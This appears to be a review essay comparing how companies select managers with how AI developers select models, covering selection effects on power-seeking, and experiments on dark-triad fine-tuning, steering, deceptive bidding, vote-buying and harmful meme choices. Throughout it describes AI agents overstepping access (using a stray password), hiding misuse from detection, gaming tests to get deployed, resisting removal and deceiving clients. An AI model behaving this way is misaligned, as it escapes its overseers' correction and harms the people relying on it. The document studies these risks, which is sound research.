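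Aviation and nuclear power have been cited as evidence that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But a plane crash harms the airline's own customers. When a coding agent uses a password it should have left alone, the customer may get the work sooner while somebody else bears the risk. Market pressure should therefore work well against agents that fail at their tasks, but less well against agents that succeed by overreaching.

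In the stray password example, the developer could select directly against using the password by detecting some of the attempts that use it and scoring them as failures. If it detects half of them, the password succeeds 40% of the time, the same as the permitted route, and its share stays at 5%. If it detects 60%, the share falls to about 0.6% after ten rounds. Detection that misses 40% of these attempts can therefore reverse the effect of selecting for results. A company choosing managers can seldom do anything comparable, because few candidates go through ten rounds of close observation and their habits are not adjusted between rounds.

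This works only against behaviour that the developer has some chance of detecting. Darwin remarks, in a passage of *On the Origin of Species* that Boudry and Friederich quote, that a breeder can act only on "external and visible characters". Suppose that one attempt in a thousand uses the password and then deletes the record of it. If the developer catches every open use and no hidden one, open use disappears at once, but hidden use still doubles its odds in every round. After ten rounds, hidden use makes up about 52% of attempts, while the developer's figures show no misuse.

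*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that alignment would be about as hard as developing the steam engine if it only required training away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. The paper raises the concern that it will require more than that.

Redwood Research describes how commercial pressure could make matters worse. A developer that keeps finding signs of bad motives in its model can release it anyway, hold it back and fall behind rivals, or train against the signs until they disappear. Training against the signs might remove the motive, but it might also leave the model better at hiding it.

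Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a clever system might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They reply that such a system would have to be selfish already, so the objection is circular. This is a fair answer to the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing. But Premise 5 requires much less, because training needs only a few attempts among thousands to reinforce, and these could come from human text or from chance. Boudry and Friederich also leave aside the argument that power is useful for nearly any goal. They have good reason to deny that competition alone makes AI systems selfish, but developers could still produce power-seeking systems in other ways.

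AI developers also largely do not understand how their systems work internally. Boudry and Friederich note that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genetics, so ignorance of the mechanism does not make selection blind. They add that potato breeders sometimes ended up with poisonous plants. Selecting for one visible quality can therefore bring in a harmful one that nobody intended.

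### Systems that did not apply

The developer decides which AI systems to train and test, whereas the people in the Essex experiment volunteered. AI selection therefore has no counterpart to the 260 employees whom a committee never considers, which removes one way the pool of human candidates becomes unrepresentative.

Something like ambition could still affect the outcome after testing begins. Redwood Research describes a type of fitness-seeker, the "deployment influence seeker", that wants to be deployed and will give up reward for it. During tests, it would behave like a job applicant who has learned what the interviewers hope to hear.

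Redwood Research discusses a test that would separate this type from a plain reward-seeker. The developer truthfully offers the system full control over its own reward inside an isolated computer, and the system has enough information to realize that accepting may stop its release. A system that wants only reward now should accept, while one that wants to be in use should refuse. A schemer should also refuse, because it needs to be in use for its later plans. The test therefore tends to catch the less ambitious systems. It also works only if the system believes the offer, and a developer that punishes every acceptance will teach the system not to believe such offers.

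Testing can recreate a form of self-selection. In a company, people who want power are more likely to compete for it. All the AI systems are tested, but the ones that want to be in use have the strongest reason to pass, though they still need the skill to do so. *The behavioral selection model* points out that a schemer may mistake a test for a real opportunity and give itself away.

### One choice, many copies

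Selecting the wrong AI model can have wider effects than promoting the wrong person, because thousands of customers may be running copies of the model the day after its release, while a bad promotion gives a company one bad manager.

Suppose, as in the example about candidates, that each selected candidate has a 12% chance of being power-seeking. If ten companies each choose a manager independently, there is about a 28% chance that none of the managers is power-seeking and almost no chance that all ten are. If the ten companies all use the same AI model, there is an 88% chance that none of them has a power-seeking system and a 12% chance that all of them do. The expected number of companies with a power-seeking manager or system is 1.2 in both cases, but harm from people is likely to be frequent and scattered, while harm from copies of one model is less likely to happen at all and much larger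 when it does.

The copies also share their weaknesses. If a certain kind of refusal leads one copy to look for a stray password, it will probably lead the others to do the same. A company that asks one copy to check another's work may not get an independent opinion. Redwood Research expects a system that wants only its own reward to report a misbehaving copy, since reporting earns the reward. A deployment influence seeker might keep quiet, because a report could lead the developer to withdraw both copies.

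Copying also has advantages for the selector. A company learns about its chief executive from a few large decisions a year, whereas a developer can study millions of actions by what is in effect the same candidate. Once the developer finds a fault, it can correct the model and replace every copy, while a company can't retrain all its managers at once. But the copies also share exactly the same flaws, a risk the company doesn't face with its managers.

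## What experiments with language models show

Studies of managers cannot test premise 5, that power-seeking is correlated with initiative and results among AI systems too. But researchers can change one trait in a model and see whether others change too, which they cannot do with a manager. They can also set up a small market, let the unsuccessful agents go bankrupt and examine the survivors.

### Training on one trait raises the others

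Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, tested whether the three dark triad traits occur together in language models. They fine-tuned finished models (trained them further) on a small set of examples taken from the questionnaires psychologists use to measure the traits. Each example paired a question about how the model would respond to a statement with the answer that scores highest on the trait being measured.

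The training sets were small, with 36 items for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy, although OpenAI's usage rules blocked 20 of the psychopathy items for its own models. A fourth set combined all three. The researchers fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, released in 2024 and 2025, and also made "light" versions by training on the opposite answers.

They then gave every version a dark triad questionnaire that shared no items with the training sets and scored each trait from 1 to 5. Models trained only on Machiavellianism scored 4.22 for that trait, up from 2.73. Their psychopathy also rose from 2.16 to 3.86 and their narcissism from 2.65 to 3.60, although they weren't trained on either trait. Models trained on narcissism scored slightly higher for Machiavellianism than for narcissism. The light versions scored well below the original models, so an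 equally small amount of data can also lower the traits.

The changes also appeared in tasks other than questionnaires. In moral dilemmas where the harmful action was wrong in principle and would also do more harm than good, the original models endorsed it 22% of the time, and the models trained on Machiavellianism endorsed it 54% of the time. In another task, the model told a stranger which of two options paid more and could gain by lying. The original models lied in 34% of trials, and the models trained on narcissism lied in 54%.

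Lulla and colleagues also tested 318 people and concluded that the models closely mirrored them. In people, the other measures accounted for about half of the differences in psychopathy, but they predicted narcissism slightly worse than guessing the average for everyone. The finding that narcissistic models lied more, as narcissistic people supposedly do, is therefore weak evidence that the models mirror people.

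The experiment shows that the dark traits are linked to one another in these models, but not that any of them is linked to initiative. The researchers trained for the dark traits directly, whereas a developer who rewards finished work does not. But if training for initiative happened to raise one of these traits, the other two would probably rise too.

### More exploitation, but not more lying

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, found that some of these traits can occur without the others. They studied one model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from 2024, and changed its internal activity while it was running instead of training it. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity down into features, many of which correspond to recognizable ideas. Turning a feature up or down is called steering.

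To find suitable features, the researchers had the model answer 140 questionnaire items twice, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one. They chose the three features that differed most between the two sets of answers. These features' labels referred to manipulation and control, disregard for social expectations, and acting without consequences.

Berg and Lulla then tested the steered model on 12 everyday scenarios, scored from 1 to 5 with higher scores for darker choices. Its average score rose from 1.38 to 2.15. Its scores for reporting a colleague's mistake for its own advantage and for claiming credit for a team's work both rose from 2 to 4. But its score stayed at 1 in the two scenarios about deception, where it could let a colleague take the blame or hide a car's defect from a buyer. It also lied no more than before steering in a version of the task with the stranger.

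The result from the lying task is weaker evidence than it looks, because the task may be unable to detect changes in this model. When Berg and Lulla explicitly instructed the model to play a Machiavellian character, its score on the 12 scenarios rose to 4.83, close to the maximum, but its answers in the lying task did not change. The claim that exploitation and deception are separate therefore rests mostly on two scenarios, which they ran five times in each condition.

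There is better evidence that other dark traits are separable. When Berg and Lulla turned up only the feature for acting without consequences, the model became more aggressive and more callous. Turning up the feature for manipulation made it more exploitative but did not affect aggression or callousness. If initiative and power-seeking were separable in the same way, a developer could reduce one without losing the other, but Berg and Lulla did not measure either.

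Their study also gives two reasons to be careful with tests of this kind. First, they found a second set of features by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic". Strengthening these features raised the model's score on the dark triad questionnaire from 2.56 to 2.96 but did not make its choices in the scenarios any darker. A model's description of itself can therefore change while its choices stay the same. Second, when they steered the model in the opposite direction, towards kindness, it endorsed harm in 40% of the dilemmas where harm was clearly wrong, up from 20%. Any disturbance to the model, whatever its direction, may shift the answers to such dilemmas.

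### Stronger models do not always behave worse

Comparing finished models is another way to test premise 5. If bad behaviour came with the ability to get results, the most capable models should behave worst.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, measured five "misaligned motives": power-seeking, curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy. They tested 13 models, mostly from 2025 and early 2026, and found that capability alone did not explain which were risky. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often in simulations where a model could pursue a harmful goal and evade a monitor.

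There are two ways to explain why similarly capable models behave so differently. Initiative and bad behaviour may not go together in AI systems, which would contradict premise 5. Or they may go together until the developer trains the bad behaviour out, which would mean that developers can see the bad behaviour and select against it. Telling these explanations apart would require testing the same model before and after that training.

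One result from Huang and colleagues does favour premise 5. Some of Alibaba's Qwen models can work with or without step-by-step reasoning, and turning it on made them more capable and raised their scores for misaligned motives. This comparison is cleaner than one between different companies' models because the underlying model is the same. But the score combines all five motives, so it could rise without any increase in power-seeking, and a capable model does not necessarily show initiative.

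An earlier study found the opposite pattern for coercive power, meaning power that depends on physical force. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then checked whether they preferred those that would give an AI more power. More capable models were generally less inclined to favour coercive power, although a few still did. Models moderately favoured other kinds of power, regardless of capability. These are stated preferences, which may not reliably predict what an agent does when, for example, it finds a password. The models also date from before 2025, and developers have since made much more use of training that rewards results.

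### Twenty agents in a market

None of these studies involves selection, but *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) does. The study put 20 agents in a market and, in each of 25 rounds, gave them all the same arithmetic problem. A typical problem was to multiply two five-digit numbers, multiply two others, and subtract the second product from the first. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task.

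The market worked as follows:

1. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong.
2. In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for each token it wrote. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.
3. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market.
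4. The researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite its system prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt to a replacement agent.

The agents never learned how the market paid them, whether their answers were right, or that they could go bankrupt. They had no memory of earlier rounds either, so they could not plan to do well, and any improvement had to come from selection among their prompts.

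The two versions put about equal pressure on the agents at the start. An average agent got 37% of answers right and wrote 309 tokens, so it could expect to lose 215 units a round in the version that charged for wrong answers and 209 in the version that charged for tokens. Either way, it would usually be bankrupt by about the fifth round. To stop losing money, an agent had to get 80% of answers right in the first version or write no more than 100 tokens in the second.

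The third version, a control, had no money. In each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. They included this control because a model asked to rewrite a prompt may tend to change it in a particular direction, which could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of selection. They ran each version ten times, with these average results.

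| What the market charged for | Right answers, first round | Right answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Nothing (control) | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

When the market charged for tokens, agents wrote about half as much. The model does arithmetic better when it writes out the steps, so their accuracy also collapsed, even though the market never rewarded or punished accuracy. Across all 1,751 agents, the number of tokens an agent wrote correlated .82 with its accuracy. The correlation was almost as strong in the control (.78), so selection did not create it. The drop in accuracy is a correlated response, and by the formula r × i, a correlation that high passes most of the selection for one trait on to the other.

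In the control, accuracy rose by 29 points even without selection. That could be chance, since there were only ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting tends to make prompts more thorough. If so, penalizing tokens had to overcome that tendency, which makes the fall to 10% more impressive. About half of the rise to 94% may have happened without selection, so that result is less impressive than it looked. The experiment did not establish that selection for accuracy increased the number of tokens at all.

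Charging for tokens also left very little variety. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single one of the original 20, which never happened in the control. Surviving prompts described the agent as "a silent calculator" or included the line "Silence is mandatory". When the market charged for wrong answers, surviving prompts included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations".

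The experiment shows the mechanism behind premise 5, but with traits unrelated to power. The agents could only submit a number, so they had no permissions to exceed and nobody to influence. Pilgrim and colleagues also chose the two traits because they already knew that reasoning at length improves a model's arithmetic. Nobody knows of a comparable correlation between initiative and power-seeking, and if there is none, selecting for initiative would not also select for power-seeking.

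It also selects prompts and leaves the model unchanged. That is more like companies dropping instructions that fail and copying those that work than like a developer training a new model. A company that chose its agents by cost and never checked their answers could get the same result by accident.

### Selecting strategies and training for approval

An older selection experiment, by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), measured something closer to concern for others. As Pilgrim and colleagues describe it, agents played a game in which they could give to one another. After each of ten generations, the most successful half survived, and new agents formed their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative and earned more. Agents running on GPT-4o became less cooperative, and those running on Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable change. However,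 the agents knew the rules and could plan, and the experiment had no control without selection, so some of the change may have come from how each model passes on advice.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) came closer to what developers do by training the models. Agents competed for an audience's approval, and the researchers fine-tuned them towards whatever won it. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, the trained agents also behaved more harmfully. This supports the general worry that rewarding one kind of success can encourage unwanted behaviour. But the agents were rewarded for pleasing people, which doesn't require initiative, and harmful behaviour includes much more than power-seeking.

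### Rewriting instructions to win contracts

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) let agents revise their own instructions. Two agents bid for a contract by describing what they could offer, and a third, playing the client, chose between them without seeing what either could really do. After one session, the bidder reviewed what had happened, rewrote its instructions and bid again. The study tested six models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max, on 50 contracts. It used GPT-4o both as the client and to identify false claims.

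When the agents weren't told whether they could deceive, rewriting raised their success rate from 2–10% of contracts to 20–48%. They also lied more. The share of sessions with at least one false claim was already very high, and rose from 84–94% to 90–98%. The share of messages containing something false rose more clearly, from 36–64% to 48–78%.

Ying and colleagues conclude that the models won more often because they deceived, but their figures do not establish this. DeepSeek's share of deceptive messages rose the most, by 20 percentage points, yet its success rate rose the least, by 16 points, while the other five models' rates each rose by at least 30. The models' new instructions may also have made them more persuasive in ways that did not involve lying.

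The researchers also told some agents to revise their instructions towards honesty. Gemini then won every contract. This does not show that honest bidding wins either, because about 40% of Gemini's messages still contained something false, and it made more false claims per session than agents that had revised freely.

Strictly speaking, this experiment tests incentives, not selection. No agent went out of business, and each one deliberately changed its own instructions to try to win. These agents resemble an employee who misses out on a promotion and decides to exaggerate more next time, whereas Pilgrim's agents resemble a workforce in which only the exaggerators are left.

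### Paying the manager

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to office politics. In each round, five agents each received 20 tokens, the game's currency, and decided how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. An agent got back only 0.32 for each token it contributed, so it earned more by keeping its tokens, even though the group did best if everyone contributed. Every five rounds the agents elected a manager, who could see who had contributed and could reward or punish them. Candidates could send voters private messages offering deals.

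When the job carried no salary, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus offered such deals, at rates of 20.0 and 12.0 per 100 turns (a turn is one agent in one round). When the researchers paid the manager an extra 5 tokens a round, the rates rose to 23.8 for Claude and 26.0 for Qwen, and three models that had offered none began to do so: Gemini 2.5 Flash (7.2), DeepSeek V3 (4.2) and Grok 3 (1.4). GPT-4o offered none in either case. Deal-making fell when the job cost the manager money.

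This experiment tests incentives. Each agent was instructed to maximize its own earnings, and the salary made the job worth having. The models that started campaigning only when the job was paid resemble Martin, who wants the post for what it brings him. They did not seek power in the sense of going beyond what the role allows, because the election rules expressly allowed private deals. The agents kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could follow to the end, which suggests that many offers were opportunistic, though breaking a deal is not in itself breaking the rules.

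The experiment does show that a model's behaviour under one set of rules can be a poor guide to its behaviour under another. GPT-4o and Gemini showed equally little tendency to buy votes without the salary, and differed only when it was added. A developer who tested both only without pay would have missed the difference. The results are rough, however. The researchers ran each setup five times and reported no margins of error, so Grok's small increase could be chance. The models were also one or two years old when the results were published.

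Good contributors did not necessarily make good managers. Without a manager, Grok contributed in only 16% of its turns and GPT-4o in nearly all. But groups with Grok as their elected manager earned more than groups with GPT-4o in that role. An organization that promoted the most cooperative worker would have made the mistake the Peter Principle describes, though here it would also have passed over a selfish worker who managed well.

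### When the safer agents won

If bad behaviour helps someone succeed, selecting for success will tend to increase it. But success and good behaviour can also go together. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten models chose internet memes to post to online communities and earned points called karma when people liked them. Some of the memes were harmful, for example because they contained slurs or mocked disabled people. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and most came out in 2025 or early 2026.

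In a tournament among all ten models, the three that chose harmful memes least often, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, took the top three places. They chose harmful memes in 22% of cases on average, compared with 46% for all ten models. The two Gemma models, which chose harmful memes about 90% of the time, came last. Selecting the top three by karma alone would have halved the rate of harmful choices.

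The researchers had designed the game so that this could happen. A harmful meme often earned the most karma if it stayed up, but moderators removed 30% of them, which made harmful memes the worse choice on average. The instructions included a warning about removal. The most successful models may therefore have been better at judging risk rather than more concerned about harm. If the risk of removal had been much lower, the contest might have favoured the models that came last. The tournament supports Boudry and Friederich's argument that what competition favours depends on what it rewards.

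Harmful memes were a gamble, but karma accumulated over many rounds, so luck had time to even out. A model that chose them would therefore have had less chance of winning by luck than a bold manager has in Goel and Thakor's tournament.

Sakib and colleagues also tested the effect of a prompt telling the model that it must reach a financial target to stay in the game. All ten models chose harmful memes more often, by 14.8 percentage points on average, and did so from the first round. Several also mentioned the harm less often in their stated reasoning. The share of GPT-5.1's harmful choices in which it acknowledged the harm fell from 100% to 43%.

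The models chose harmful memes even without a threat to their own survival, so an instinct for self-preservation does not fully explain the choice. When the researchers had three of the models advise a client instead of investing for themselves, those models chose harmful memes more often, by 9.1 points on average.

The study also reports that punishment fails to deter the models. They chose a harmful meme 63% of the time after moderators had removed one of their posts, compared with 35% after a round without a removal. But models that often choose harmful memes also have more posts removed, so they account for more of the rounds that follow a removal. This gap could appear even if punishment made every model slightly more careful.

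An earlier prompting experiment found similar effects in debates. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told four models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4, that only one could win and that the losers would be removed from the platform. On social questions, a combined score for exaggeration, inflammatory language, aggression and flattery rose from 0.27 to 1.18, and a score for factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26. Adding a neutral judge who commented on the quality of the arguments lowered the combined score to 0.71.

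Both studies show that models behave worse when told their survival is at stake, which matters to anyone who writes instructions for agents. The studies do not show what selection would do, because neither replaced a model with a successor that behaved differently.

### The experiment that is missing

The experiments that put models in competition, or trained them for success, differ in what they tested and in how old their models are.

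| Study | What it tests | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Selection, by agents who knew the rules | Three models from 2024 or earlier |
| El and Zou | Training for approval | Models from 2025 or earlier |
| Ma and colleagues | Prompting | Four models from 2025 in the main test |
| Ying and colleagues | Incentives, with one revision | Six models from 2025 |
| Seyedin and colleagues | Incentives | Six models, mostly from 2024 and 2025 |
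| Pilgrim and colleagues | Selection, with a control | Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2026 |
| Sakib and colleagues | Prompting, and a contest without replacement | Ten models, mostly from 2025 and early 2026 |

None of these experiments selects for initiative and then measures power-seeking, and none uses models as strong as the best available in December 2026.

Researchers could adapt Pilgrim's market to fill the gap. The agents would work on tasks with obstacles, such as a server that denies access, and each task would have a permitted solution that takes persistence to find. The researchers would replace agents that finished few tasks with altered copies of those that finished many. They would measure how much access the surviving agents took beyond what each task needed, as Azarm and colleagues do, and compare this with a control group in which agents were replaced at random. In a second version,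 they could train the models on finished tasks instead of rewriting their prompts, which would be closer to what developers do.

The researchers would also have to select agents on tasks that offer no chance to overreach, then test the survivors on tasks that do. If using a stray password helps an agent finish, selection will favour using it directly, as Hendrycks predicts, and the result will not show whether power-seeking also comes along with initiative when it brings no advantage. The researchers would probably also need more than ten runs of each version, since ten were too few for Pilgrim and colleagues to tell a 29-point rise in accuracy from chance.

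## Choosing leaders differently

Developers don't yet have such an experiment to learn from, but they can look at how organizations have tried to choose better people. One of the oldest methods leaves part of the decision to chance.

### Drawing lots

In the 1600s, powerful families in Basel used their influence to get their candidates into professorships at the city's university. A 1718 law was meant to stop this. The university's governing body first checked the candidates' qualifications. If more than three qualified, the professors were divided by lot into three groups, and each group nominated one candidate by secret vote. The winner was then drawn by lot from the three nominees.

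Berger, Osterloh and colleagues (2020), in *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, tested a similar rule for a different purpose, which was to reduce hubris. They define hubris as overconfidence combined with abusing power for one's own benefit. They theorize that winning a contest confirms overconfident people's belief that they are exceptional, which makes them more willing to benefit themselves at others' expense. A draw doesn't confirm this belief, because everyone knows that luck played a part.

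The researchers put 864 students in Zurich into 144 groups of six and had everyone answer 30 general-knowledge questions under time pressure. The top scorer became leader in a third of the groups. Another third chose their leader by a random draw among all six members, and the rest by a random draw among the three top scorers. Each leader then divided money among the group. An equal split gave each member 210 points, and a default option gave the leader slightly more than the others. The leader could also selfishly take 270 points and leave the others 130 each, or take 370 and leave them 10 each. The greediest option reduced the group's total to 420 points, compared with 1,260 under an equal split. Leaders counted as overconfident if they thought they had answered more questions correctly than they had.

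| How the group got its leader | Leaders' average quiz score | Selfish splits by overconfident leaders | Selfish splits by other leaders | Selfish splits by all leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 15.5 | 11 of 28 (39%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 15 of 48 (31%) |
| Draw among all six | 11.8 | 6 of 17 (35%) | 8 of 31 (26%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |
| Draw among the top three | 12.1 | 3 of 25 (12%) | 10 of 23 (43%) | 13 of 48 (27%) |

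Overconfident leaders made selfish splits much less often when they were drawn from the shortlist than when they won a contest. The researchers estimated that a highly overconfident leader would make a selfish split 42% of the time after a contest, 32% after a draw among everyone, and 10% after a draw from the shortlist.

But the other leaders behaved worse when they were drawn by lot from the shortlist, for reasons nobody has established, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Across all leaders, selfish splits fell only from 15 to 13, which could easily be chance. Berger and colleagues leave the other leaders aside because, by their definition, only overconfident people can show hubris. But an organization is affected by all its leaders. On this evidence, a shortlist lottery would change which leaders abuse their power more than it would change how many do.

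The lottery also selected less able leaders, who answered 3.4 fewer questions correctly than contest winners. This gap would shrink with more candidates. If ability follows a bell curve and the test measures it perfectly, a leader drawn at random from the best three of six candidates is on average about 0.56 standard deviations less able than the best one. With 100 candidates, the difference is about 0.31. The shortlist also has to be based on a relevant test. A general-knowledge quiz is a poor guide to leadership, and the test of decision-making skill that Weidmann and colleagues used would probably be better.

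A shortlist lottery may also reduce the advantage of taking bigger risks, whether or not it changes how winners feel. In the earlier example of ten equally able candidates, the one who took bigger risks won about 18% of the time when the company chose the candidate with the best result. If the company draws lots among the top three, her chance falls to about 12%, close to the 10% she would have if all ten took equal risks. She still reaches the shortlist more often than the others, but once she is on it, finishing first gives her no better chance than finishing third.

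Choosing a leader at random may also help a group work together. In *Inspecting the emperor's clothes*, Haslam, McGarty and colleagues (1998) gave groups of Australian students a survival exercise. Groups with a randomly chosen leader did better than groups that had chosen theirs systematically, for example by taking the top scorer on a leadership questionnaire. In a second experiment, groups with a randomly chosen leader also did better than groups without a leader, and their members stuck more closely to the group's decisions. Haslam and colleagues suggest that systematically chosen leaders may assert their superiority and so weaken the group's sense of common identity.

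Ahuja, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)easy Lies the Head That Wears the Crown*, got a similar result with 119 students in Delhi. But their questionnaire asked people to rate their own leadership skills, so the study compared random selection with picking whoever rated themselves highest. It also had only seven groups for each method, too few to rule out chance. The paper cites experiments that point the other way. Goldman and Fraas (1965) found that leaders chosen for their ability at the task did best, and Brandts and colleagues (2014) found that elected leaders improved their groups' results more than randomly chosen ones did.

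### Winning and entitlement

The case for lotteries rests largely on the idea that winning a contest makes people feel entitled, and the evidence for this is mixed. In *When and why leaders put themselves first*, De Cremer and van Dijk (2005) told students that they shared 900 guilders with four other people and could take what they liked. Students who believed chance had made them leaders took 205 guilders on average, while followers took 188. An equal share was 180, so even a leader chosen by lottery may feel that being leader entitles her to more.

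In a second experiment, every participant was told that they were a leader and that they had scored either high or low on managerial skills. Those told they had scored high took more. This suggests a weakness in the Basel method, because people drawn from a shortlist know they were among the best candidates.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Entitled at the Top* describes research by Nicholas Hays and Steven Blader, who found that people who feel they have not earned their high status are more generous than those who feel entitled to it. *Winning a competition predicts dishonest behavior* (Schurr and Ritov, 2016) reported that people who had beaten someone in a contest were more likely than losers to steal money in a later, unrelated game, while success that came from luck had no such effect.

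However, *Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?* (Colman, Pulford and colleagues, 2022) did not reproduce the main result in two larger experiments, with 259 and 275 students. In the first, students rolled dice in private and paid themselves according to the score, so honest players would have taken 175 pence on average. Winners took an average of 213 pence, losers 204, and students who had not competed 203. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. In the second experiment, winners felt no more entitled than anyone else.

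In *Because I (don't) deserve it*, Fries and Parra (2021) gave some students money based on how well they did a task and gave others money at random, then let them lie about a die roll to keep more of it. When pay depended on performance, high earners lied more than low earners, but no more than people who got their money by chance. The gap came from low earners lying less, perhaps because they felt they didn't deserve the money. If that is right, replacing a contest with a lottery would not make the winner any more honest.

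Gaudeul and Keser (2017), in *The social preferences of democratically elected decision makers*, found that elected decision makers were more altruistic than those chosen at random or for their ability. An election is also a contest, but winning one may make people feel they owe something to their voters.

None of this research covers AI, so applying it to AI systems is inference. A developer could draw lots among the best-scoring versions of a model, but this would do little to prevent entitlement, because a version does not normally learn that it has beaten the others. The draw would reduce the advantage of a version that came first by luck, but repeating the tests would also do that, without giving up any ability.

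A lottery also cannot improve on the pool it draws from. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) note that randomly chosen leaders are exactly as likely to be malevolent as the population they come from, whereas good selection could do better. Similarly, if training had taught every version to use the stray password, it would make no difference which one the developer drew. A lottery helps only if the pool is sound and the harm comes from competing or winning.

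### Asking people who have worked with the candidate

A candidate's superiors see her results, but her peers and subordinates see how she gets them. This difference matters because the dark triad traits barely show in job performance. Many companies therefore use 360-degree assessments, which collect ratings from a manager's superiors, peers and subordinates.

One colleague's opinion is a weak guide, but averaging several helps. If any two colleagues' ratings correlate at r, the average of k colleagues' ratings has a reliability of

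reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Reliability here means how closely that average would match the average from another k colleagues. If r is .30, reliability is .30 for one colleague's rating, .68 for the average of five, and .81 for the average of ten.

Averaging ratings removes only the errors that raters do not share. If a candidate has charmed all ten colleagues, they will agree and all be wrong. Time is the best protection against this, because the good first impression narcissists make tends to fade. A former subordinate who worked for the candidate for two years and no longer depends on him is likely to be a better judge than an interview panel.

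Althaus and Baumann think other people's ratings are harder to manipulate than self-descriptions, but warn that a malevolent candidate may have fooled, bribed or pressured the raters. They point to top-secret security clearances, for which investigators interview former spouses, colleagues and neighbours. Few people would accept this intrusion for an ordinary job, but it may be reasonable for a powerful post.

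*Human Me Sources or Human We Sources* (2024) cites evidence that narcissism can change during adulthood, partly in response to early experiences at work. The opinion of someone who knew the candidate well ten years ago may therefore be out of date.

Nobody in this literature discusses ratings of AI systems, but some of the reasoning seems to apply to them. A developer needs opinions less than a company does, because it can read complete logs of what an agent did. A short test is like a first interview, so logs of long tasks and months of use should be more informative. But each round of training can change the model, so a good record for last year's version is only weak evidence about this year's. The developer could also ask other AI agents that had worked under the model to rate it, though copies of the model would add little because they share its weaknesses.

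### Testing character

Employers can also try to measure character directly. Integrity tests ask about topics such as theft, rule-breaking and past conduct, while personality questionnaires cover broader traits. These traits are worth measuring if people answer truthfully, because in research that de Vries reviewed, people who were less honest and humble committed more misconduct at work and made more unethical business decisions. He also argues that questions about how someone behaves "as a leader" should predict leadership better than general questions, because people answer more consistently when they have one setting in mind.

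However, applicants can often guess which answers an employer wants. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that job applicants exaggerate qualities such as conscientiousness and emotional stability, and that people can easily make themselves look better or worse on a questionnaire when asked to.

A made-up example shows how much faked answers can weaken a test. Suppose that 10 of 100 applicants are callous, and that the test fails 80% of callous people and 10% of everyone else when they answer truthfully. If all the applicants are truthful, 2 callous applicants and 81 others pass, so 2.4% of those who pass are callous. If three quarters of the callous applicants instead fake their answers well enough to pass, about 8 callous applicants pass. They make up 9% of those who pass, compared with 10% of all applicants. The test is then almost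 useless, and about 9 of the 11 people it fails are not callous.

The applicants who are best at faking may also be the ones an employer most needs to catch. Althaus and Baumann, whose main concern is dictators, argue that the most dangerous people have good self-control and know how important it is to hide their character. Such people rarely receive a diagnosis or go to prison, yet much of the research on psychopaths uses prisoners. Althaus and Baumann therefore call for "manipulation-proof" measures of malevolence, tests that people cannot easily game.

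No such measure existed when they wrote, and they found problems with each possible measure. Tests in which people perform a task without knowing which trait it measures seemed to predict poorly. Brain scans might one day detect pleasure, or a lack of distress, when someone watches another person in pain. But researchers would have to develop such a scan using people already known to be malevolent, most likely diagnosed psychopaths, who may differ from those who have escaped notice. A government could also misuse a trusted test by declaring its opponents psychopaths. And it may be unfair to judge people by their brains instead of by what they have done.

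Althaus and Baumann still think the work is worthwhile, because suspicion alone rarely stops anyone. Many people distrusted Hitler and Stalin early on, but without objective evidence others could dismiss their warnings as slander. An accurate test that everyone trusted would have made the danger common knowledge. But powerful candidates would have to agree to take the test, and their supporters would have to accept the result.

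### Language models that present themselves well

Althaus and Baumann themselves apply part of their argument to AI. They suggest that AI systems might come to behave malevolently if such behaviour proved useful in training, and that developers should therefore set up training to reward cooperation and trustworthiness. They also suggest screening the people whose feedback shapes a powerful system, since those people could pass on their own faults.

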